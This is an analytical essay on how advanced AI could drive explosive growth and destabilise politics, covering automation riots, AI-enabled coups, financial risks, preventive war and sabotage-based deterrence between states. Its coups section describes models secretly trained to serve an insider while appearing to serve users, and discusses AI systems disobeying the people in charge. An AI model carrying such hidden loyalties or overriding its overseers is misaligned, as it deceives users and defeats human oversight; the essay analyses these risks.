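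The model's projections depend on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth were constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

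Both simulations use the same σ. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to weak links, but these results suggest that the speed of automation matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, because the blogger expects automation sooner than Jones considers.

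The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

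### Would a ceiling prevent an explosion?

Output can rise quickly even if there is a limit on how far it can rise. Output growing at 30% a year takes almost nine years to increase tenfold, so even the strict limit in the example leaves room for most of a decade of explosive growth. If the same increase took 50 years, growth would be under 5% a year. A sceptic has to argue that the limit is very low or that output will approach it slowly.

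Binder similarly replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have found a way to automate the last tasks. But this would require workers to move to those tasks quickly, and a displaced accountant might need years of training to become an electrician.

Automation could also be slow because some tasks are much harder to automate than others. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years would never count as explosive, but they think the change from noticeable economic effects to full automation could plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years. Each task that firms automate removes a bottleneck, so the last few tasks automated raise output the most. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce slow growth for decades and then a sudden surge, which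 would be harder to prepare for than a gradual acceleration.

Which tasks need people also matters. Childcare and live music could remain human and take up most of what people spend, which would hold down measured economic growth. But making steel, chips or robots requires neither, so the machine economy in Binder's calculation could keep doubling. A weak link protects against such an industrial explosion only if building more machines depends on it. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if people's preference for human services restrained measured output. For questions of war and political power, factory output matters more than measured economic growth.

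### Laws, institutions and the pace of change

Governments could deliberately create bottlenecks by restricting large training runs, limiting the data AI companies may use, or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and the cost of training AI keeps falling. They point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans.

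That history shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about a government's power over its own hospitals and courts. Binder's argument from competition gives some reason to doubt that domestic limits would hold. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States held back alone, China would gain a far larger industrial base. An effective limit would need agreement among nearly all the countries able to build an automated economy.

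Binder also considers slow adoption minor, since a few years of delay are small next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But slower adoption matters for political stability because it gives people longer to adjust once the upheaval begins, whereas a later date for AGI postpones it. If laws, training and old habits stretched a tenfold increase from ten years to 50, growth would be slower than China's was during its boom.

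Institutions might also break down under the strain and stop growth. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a scenario, presented as an unlikely extreme, in which competition from AI discourages people from learning skills and human productivity collapses. A few companies control much of the economy, and output might shrink dramatically. Growth models usually assume working institutions. However, a machine economy that no longer needed skilled people could presumably keep growing as long as somebody kept order.

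### What the evidence can settle so far

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of about a hundred. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates from economists at the OECD, who expect AI to add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year, and from Epoch AI, which expects 30. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that one well-known low estimate, of about 1% of American output over a decade, is essentially based on AI's abilities staying at their 2023 level.

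The disagreement remains even if we assume very capable AI. RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. Growth in the second world was higher by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, which RAND treats as an upper bound on the benefit. That would more than double normal growth, but it is far below 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth. They judged five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, failures of AI alignment and faulty statistics. They judged the other four very unlikely to do so: disappointing research, a preference for human services, the record of earlier technologies and physical limits. The small chances that individual objections will prove right can still add up, and nobody has tested growth models under conditions like these. Erdil and Besiroglu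 concluded that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low.

As of 2026, the best sign of a coming boom is investment. Windfall Trust reports an estimate that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will roughly double to $755 billion in 2026 and reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States. This shows that the companies expect large returns, but they could be wrong. Todd found that forecasters who expected no large effect from AI on output or employment by now have been right.

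AI's lack of a visible effect on growth so far is weak evidence about what would happen after AGI. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects only modest effects on growth in the medium term. Robot production and the number of physical jobs that machines can do would give earlier warning of explosive growth than national output would.

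Slow growth would not necessarily mean a safe transition. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software might add little to national output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

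## How economic upheaval could break political order

Fast growth by itself doesn't usually bring down governments. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades under the same ruling party, and rising incomes probably helped keep the party in power. The danger is that during an AI boom, workers could lose their livelihoods, rulers could stop needing their citizens, lenders could lose their money, and some countries could fall far behind others. Some of these changes would weaken governments, while others might strengthen governments and leave people unable to replace them.

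### Losing a livelihood

England had its largest wave of unrest in 1830, when farm labourers rioted in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. They committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting and machine-breaking. One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one person do the work of five.

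*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. Riots broke out in 26% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 14% of the others. This difference doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or something else may have caused both.

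To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though soil had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades. With this method, the estimated effect of each extra recorded machine was about 6.5 riots, up from about 0.4 in the simple comparison.

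The larger figure probably exaggerates the effect of a single machine, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of these. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine added about 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the number of riots in an average parish.

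The machines had only a third as much effect on rioting in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. They had more effect where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples. But if the results are right, people are more likely to riot when they have no other way to earn a living. AGI could therefore be more dangerous than earlier machines, because it could take over the jobs that displaced workers would move to as well as the ones they lost. That would leave only physical work, and robots might eventually do that too.

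Wages might give little warning of the harm automation could do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. A government could therefore see pay rise for years and conclude that automation was harmless.

Recent automation has affected elections more than public order. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US local labour markets where industry had adopted more robots, after accounting for trade and other explanations. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. But Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so even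 a small effect could have changed the result. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries and found that those more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

Voters can replace a government in an election without breaking the political order. The British state also survived the Swing riots. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. Members of Parliament had reason to fear a revolution if they refused reform.

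### When rulers no longer need people

Governments have long depended on their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence protects people at least as much as elections do. Even dictators need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A modern economy also needs educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

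If AI did most of the work, governments could get their revenue from AI companies. Automated police and armies would follow orders that people might refuse, and better surveillance could let governments stop protests before they started. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

A government that earns its money from oil has less reason to invest in its people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that AI would have the same effect. They also worry that today's power structures could become permanent, with no way for ordinary people to rise.

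*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries that spend a lot of oil money on their citizens. Both are long-lasting monarchies whose rulers do not share power, so citizens cannot change their leaders.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive if they exist before the money arrives. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace, so their history could make the danger look smaller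 than it is.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the strikes, political movements and new laws that might stop them. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence might likewise act before that happens, and Jedlička thinks this anticipation could cause the worst disruption.

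This makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but it also means more conflict. Resistance works best while people still have leverage, because a strike by workers whom machines could replace the next day would cost their employer very little.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

A coup could happen within days, whereas loss of leverage might take decades. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a government, because AI systems could do work that now requires many willing people. Those people can refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days.

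A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot with ten people would stay secret about 90% of the time, but one with a thousand would stay secret only about once in 23,000 times. If AI systems replaced most of the thousand, the plot would be much easier to hide.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

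- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while appearing to serve its users. If the army later used that model, or if the model helped to train its successors, the loyalty could spread.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match.

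No coup has used AI in this way, so the argument is based on what the systems could do and how earlier coups failed. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and the shortage of robots would limit what plotters could do by force. But they might only need to control the capital and its communications until everyone else gave in, rather than defeat the whole country.

The most direct safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to have independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. This would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide. But it requires AI systems to judge which orders are lawful and sometimes disobey the people in charge, which could make it harder for humans to keep control of AI.

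In a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many groups. This would make it harder for any one group to gain exclusive access to it, but would also give more people the chance to misuse AI.

### When AI debts go bad

AI could also cause an economic crisis by disappointing investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

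The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026). That is over twice last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure at Slightly More Than $4 Trillion* (2026). That figure measures obligations, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, rather than expected losses.

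Suppose a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports strong sales and the AI company appears well funded. If the AI company then earns less than it hoped and stops buying, the chipmaker loses a customer and its investment falls in value at the same time. A third company may have borrowed to build a data centre for the AI company, counting on the rent to repay its lenders. The lenders may not know how much they depend on the same few AI companies.

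The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that loans for data centres often last more than ten years, while a building that cannot hold the latest chips could become outdated much sooner. AI could therefore cause losses even if it succeeds. If faster research produced much better chips, companies with the old ones might be unable to repay their debts.

The July report also describes a test in which investors lose faith in AI's profits, the US stock market falls 45% over six quarters, and riskier companies pay much more to borrow. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, which is itself about half the value of the world's stock markets. Even so, the Bank estimated that Britain's output would fall by only 2.2 percentage points. British banks had already passed tests that covered a shock of this size.

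But the test assumed that government debt markets would keep working. Many governments now have large debts, so they would be less able to rescue banks or support the unemployed than in earlier crises.

A financial crisis on this scale would probably strain democracies without destroying them. In a study of more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies since 1870, Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, for instance from 10% to 13%, and that most of the political effects faded within ten years. Some cases were much worse than the average. The Great Depression helped to end democracy in Germany, though not in Britain or the United States.

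### Countries left behind

If one economy grew by 30% a year and another by 3%, the first would grow tenfold relative to the second within a decade. This would shift military power between the countries and could also cause trouble inside the slower one.

A country that earns much of its income from call centres or programming for foreign companies could lose that income to AI run abroad. Parliament could have taxed the landowners who profited from threshing machines to help the Swing rioters, because both groups lived in the same country. The Philippine government could not tax an AI company in California in the same way. It could tax the use of AI at home, but local businesses would then pay more for it.

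The boom could also make debt more expensive in countries that gain little from it. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. Suppose a country grows by 1% a year and its government's debt equals a year's national output. If the interest rate after inflation rises from 1% to 4%, the government needs a budget surplus, before interest payments, of about 3% of output to stop its debt from growing faster than the economy. It would have to raise taxes or cut spending when many people might be losing their jobs. A country growing at 10% could easily pay the same rate.

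The rise in interest rates would take time to affect budgets, because governments pay the old rate on each bond until it matures. AI software also spreads quickly, with free models only months behind the best ones, so poorer countries might share in more of the gains than they did during the industrial revolution. Getting enough chips and robots would be harder for them.

### Would abundance keep the peace?

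Growth could also make conflict less attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could give everyone a lifestyle that "today's billionaires would envy". Rendall and colleagues set out the hopeful case that growth could ease tensions and encourage liberal government, and that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict.

A simple model shows how wealth could discourage fighting. Suppose two groups share everything equally, and either could start a fight in which the winner takes all and the loser dies. Suppose too that each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, and that life at bare subsistence is no better than death. If each group has twice the subsistence income, it gains from fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. At 50 times subsistence it needs a chance above 85%, and at 5,000 times, above 92%. The threshold rises because richer people have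 more to lose by dying, while winning still only doubles their income.

The result assumes that the loser dies. If the loser instead kept a small fixed share of the total, abundance would make no difference in this model, because both sides would be gambling over the same proportions.

Some things, such as land, stay scarce however much an economy produces. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who calls the end of scarcity a mirage. If average income rose tenfold and people spent the same share of it on land, the price of land would rise about tenfold. Someone whose income had stayed the same could afford only a tenth as much land, even if food and medicine had become very cheap. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so some people might struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

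Abundance is a good remedy for unrest over food and wages, but it does little to deter a coup by someone who is already rich and wants to rule. Status stays scarce however rich a society becomes, because it depends on rank. Power is even scarcer, because a country can have only one supreme ruler, and anyone without power depends on the generosity of those who have it.

### Paying people and protecting their leverage

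Redistribution would be cheap after an economic explosion but much harder with modest growth. If wages make up 60% of output and automation eliminates all of them while output grows tenfold, replacing them would take only 6% of the new total. Cognitive work accounts for a third of output. If automating all of it raised output by only 18%, as Jones and Tonetti estimated, replacing the lost pay would take about 28% of the new total. Governments could therefore struggle most when AI has replaced many office workers but robots have not yet made the economy boom.

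Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let society adopt the technology without making some people much poorer. The evidence from nearby towns supports the general idea that alternatives reduce unrest. But the study did not measure whether welfare payments prevented riots, and England already had a poor relief system in 1830, though it was under strain.

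One proposal is a token tax, which would charge for AI use by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model processes. *Position* argues that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. However, Kulveit and colleagues point out that people living on government payments would depend on the state more than ever, while the state would depend on them less. A government could stop paying its critics. Giving people shares in AI companies instead would make them less dependent on yearly budgets, but a government that controlled the courts and the police could still take the shares away.

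Payments would therefore need safeguards against a seizure of power to protect them, and people could win both more easily while governments still needed human workers and soldiers. England had more time than the world may have with AI. Inventors had been improving the threshing machine for over forty years before the riots, and Parliament passed the Reform Act two years after the riots began.

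## Shifts in power and preventive war

If one country's economy or research sped up much more than another's, the slower country might start a preventive war, which is a war begun now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. But the shift in power doesn't by itself explain a war, because the two countries could make a deal instead.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

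War is costly, so two states could both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls their failure to do this the central puzzle about war. In his example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), and both prefer any split that gives each more than that.

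Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*A and *c*B. Both states then prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The more war costs, the wider this range. This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because states can add payments or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example.

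Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and a reason to bluff about them. If both states in the example were sure they would win, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both.

States can't always correct a rival's misjudgment of their strength by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia badly underestimated the Japanese forces. Japan could not just announce how good its forces were, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a powerful AI hacking system would have the same difficulty, since a demonstration would show its rival what to fix.

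The other reason is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach a bargain they both prefer because one cannot guarantee that it will keep its word later. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but no court could enforce the promise. Both states know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

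In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. A country with superintelligence might dictate borders and terms of trade without fighting. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons for war to superintelligence and considers commitment problems the more serious danger.

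### How large and how sudden a shift has to be

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed oil field. They value next year's revenue at 0.9 times this year's, the following year's at 0.81 times, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The winner of a war would keep all of it. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost it *c*, so fighting now is worth 5 − *c* to that state.

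If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole year's revenue, worth 1. Next year its chance of winning falls to 0.1 and stays there. War would then be worth only 1 − *c*, and the rival would have to offer it no more than that, or nothing at all if *c* is above 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − *c*)

The state fights if 5 − *c* is larger than this, which is true whenever war costs it less than 4. Its rival would promise it more in later years to avoid a war, but would have no reason to keep the promise.

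If the chance of winning falls only to 0.46, war next year would be worth 4.6 − *c*. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.6 − *c*), or 5.14 − 0.9*c*. This is more than the 5 − *c* from fighting now, even if war costs nothing, so the state never fights.

| Chance of winning next year | The declining state fights if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | It never fights |
| 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 0.42 | 2.2 |
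| 0.40 or lower | 4 |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If a declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.04 a year, it would not fight, because each year its rival could compensate it for the next small loss out of that year's revenue. The same drop in one year could start a war. Faster technological progress could therefore make war more likely even if it changed nothing else about the two countries.

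The table also shows that if war is very costly, the state won't start one even when it faces the largest shift in power. However weak the state expects to become, its rival can still offer it a full year's revenue, and fighting a war that costs 4 or more is worth no more than that. Fearon's printed formula leaves out the fact that next year's offer can't fall below zero. With these numbers, the formula implies that the state would fight a war that cost up to 31, or three times the value of everything at stake.

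*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could win by fighting. Powell measures the damage from war as the share of the prize it destroys, and has the declining state make the offers, so that state keeps the part of the prize that war would have destroyed. With the numbers above, the declining state would fight only if war destroyed less than about 24% of the prize.

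The harm from a nuclear war would far outweigh the value of almost anything states normally argue about. But in these models, the harm of war is relative to what the states could win or lose. If leaders believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their regime or kill their people, their own survival would be at stake, and they might accept a terrible war.

Better information would make war less likely between two states that had overestimated their own strength, but it could make war more likely if it confirmed that a dangerous shift in power was coming. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, because the occupation made Britain more certain of his aims.

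Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid a preventive war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to do this by allowing their rivals "compensation". The equivalent for AI might be to share models and chips or to slow down, though the rival would need some way to check that this was happening.

### What states have done when they feared decline

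The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the states most likely to start major wars are strong military powers that expect a deep decline. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them.

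Fearon doubts that German leaders' fear of decline caused the First World War by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear probably made them more willing to risk war, which then came partly for other reasons.

The early nuclear programmes are closer to the case of AI, because a single new technology threatened to change the balance of power within a few years. After 1945 some Americans wanted to use the country's nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should prepare for superintelligence, write that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered a strike on the Soviet Union. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US navy secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace. President Truman's government disowned the idea,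 and in 1954 Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war.

The same question came up over China. Kennedy's officials studied ways to destroy its nuclear programme, and in 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. According to an earlier State Department study, a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, while an attack would be very damaging politically.

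The Soviet Union also debated attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after clashes on the Chinese border. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Americans made it clear that they disapproved, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

States have been more willing to attack when the target could not hit back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. This fits the model, in which the expected damage from a war can deter a state from attacking even when it faces a large shift in power.

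The Cuban missile crisis is a reason not to rely on that restraint. In 1962 the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. Superintelligence could cause a much larger shift in power than those missiles or a first Chinese bomb, so the peaceful outcomes of the 1950s and 1960s are only moderately reassuring.

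The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) add that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a decision to build weapons. If a rival can see the programme, it can deter it by threatening to attack. War becomes likely when such programmes are hard to see, because one state may hope to finish in secret and the other may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

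### Would leaders go to war over AI?

For AI to cause a preventive war, leaders would have to notice that a rival was about to pull ahead, expect the consequences to be severe, and think they could stop the rival without unacceptable losses.

Rival states would probably notice a large AI project. Companies announce their plans, and the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that security at most AI companies is lax and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals even when much less is at stake.

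It would be much harder to judge how close the project was to success. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not how good the software inside has become. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might misjudge a rival's abilities even if development took place in the open, and that future projects could spread their computing over many hidden sites. If progress were fast enough, even a correct report could be badly out of date by the time it reached a president. A government could therefore miss a real threat, or launch an attack because it believed in a threat that did not exist.

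Leaders might also notice the rapid progress but doubt that it would change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. This would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less careful about losing control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that many American security analysts already know the arguments and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts don't. AI companies have also said openly that AI could shift the balance of power. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

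A state can understand the argument for preventive war without being sure enough of its own decline to start one. Suppose the declining state in the example isn't certain that its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and will find out only next year. If it thinks the fall is 50% likely, it fights only if war costs less than about 3.2. At 25%, the limit is about 1.9. At 10%, it never fights, because a 10% chance of a 0.4 fall is an average fall of 0.04, the same as in the case where its chance of winning falls to 0.46.

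Doubt therefore makes war much less likely, but it might not last. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic changed many forecasts within weeks. If a government stopped doubting just as its rival began to pull ahead, it would have little time to consider alternatives to an attack.

A state considering a preventive attack would have to decide whether it could work. Neither the United States nor China could conquer the other, and destroying data centres would leave researchers, knowledge and factories in place. If the rival rebuilt in six months, the attacker would have gained only that much time and made an enemy. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, and they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND,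 a research organisation. But they think leaders might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

A deliberate, full-scale war over AI therefore seems unlikely, mostly because the attacker would lose so much. If each of the three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be one in eight. But the conditions are related, because a visible intelligence explosion would make the danger easier to notice and to believe, and might also persuade leaders that an attack was worth the losses.

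Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, a weaker state, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. In the model, however, a state with only a 0.2 chance of winning today values war at 2 − *c*, and won't fight if its losses from war, *c*, are 1 or more, even if it expects to become powerless next year. Copeland's theory also predicts that strong states, not weak ones, start major wars. A weak state would have more reason to try sabotage, because it doesn't require winning a war.

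### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is cheaper than war, so states that would never invade a rival might still attack its computers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang think this could help to keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument goes as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence alone could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of superintelligence could destroy everyone. Rivals would see either as a threat to their survival.
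2. They would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to get there.
3. They could carry out the threat in stages. They might start with spying and secret tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. Each state would expect this, so it would give up trying to get superintelligence alone and might accept inspections.

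The name MAIM is meant to recall mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because MAIM works by prevention, it doesn't depend on being able to retaliate, or on the victim knowing who was responsible.

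Wildeford and Delaney object that it is unclear whether the paper predicts or recommends this situation. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats it as a forecast that countries will attack foreign data centres or their power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as both a prediction and a recommendation. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and that agreed rules would make this less dangerous.

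### Where would the red line be?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that a rival can't take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, and that the other side can tell when the rival has crossed it.

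Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because superintelligence might follow before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a fight.

Events since he wrote support this second point. OpenAI's agents now complete a growing share of their research tasks unaided. If that share keeps rising, a foreign government may be unable to identify a particular day when people stopped doing the research.

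Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also think a vague red line can still work. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks might lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This comparison isn't very convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas people outside a company might not notice that it was automating more of its research.

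Inspections would make it easier to see whether a rival had crossed the line. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably call that blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to accept inspections gradually because the alternative is an all-out race.

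### Could sabotage stop a determined rival?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed AI progress but never stopped it.

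Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and its supply chains are so fragile, they think, that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting the hardware and supply chains would take time and money that a company would rather spend on staying ahead. That is true for now, but it suggests the threat would weaken as data centres became better protected.

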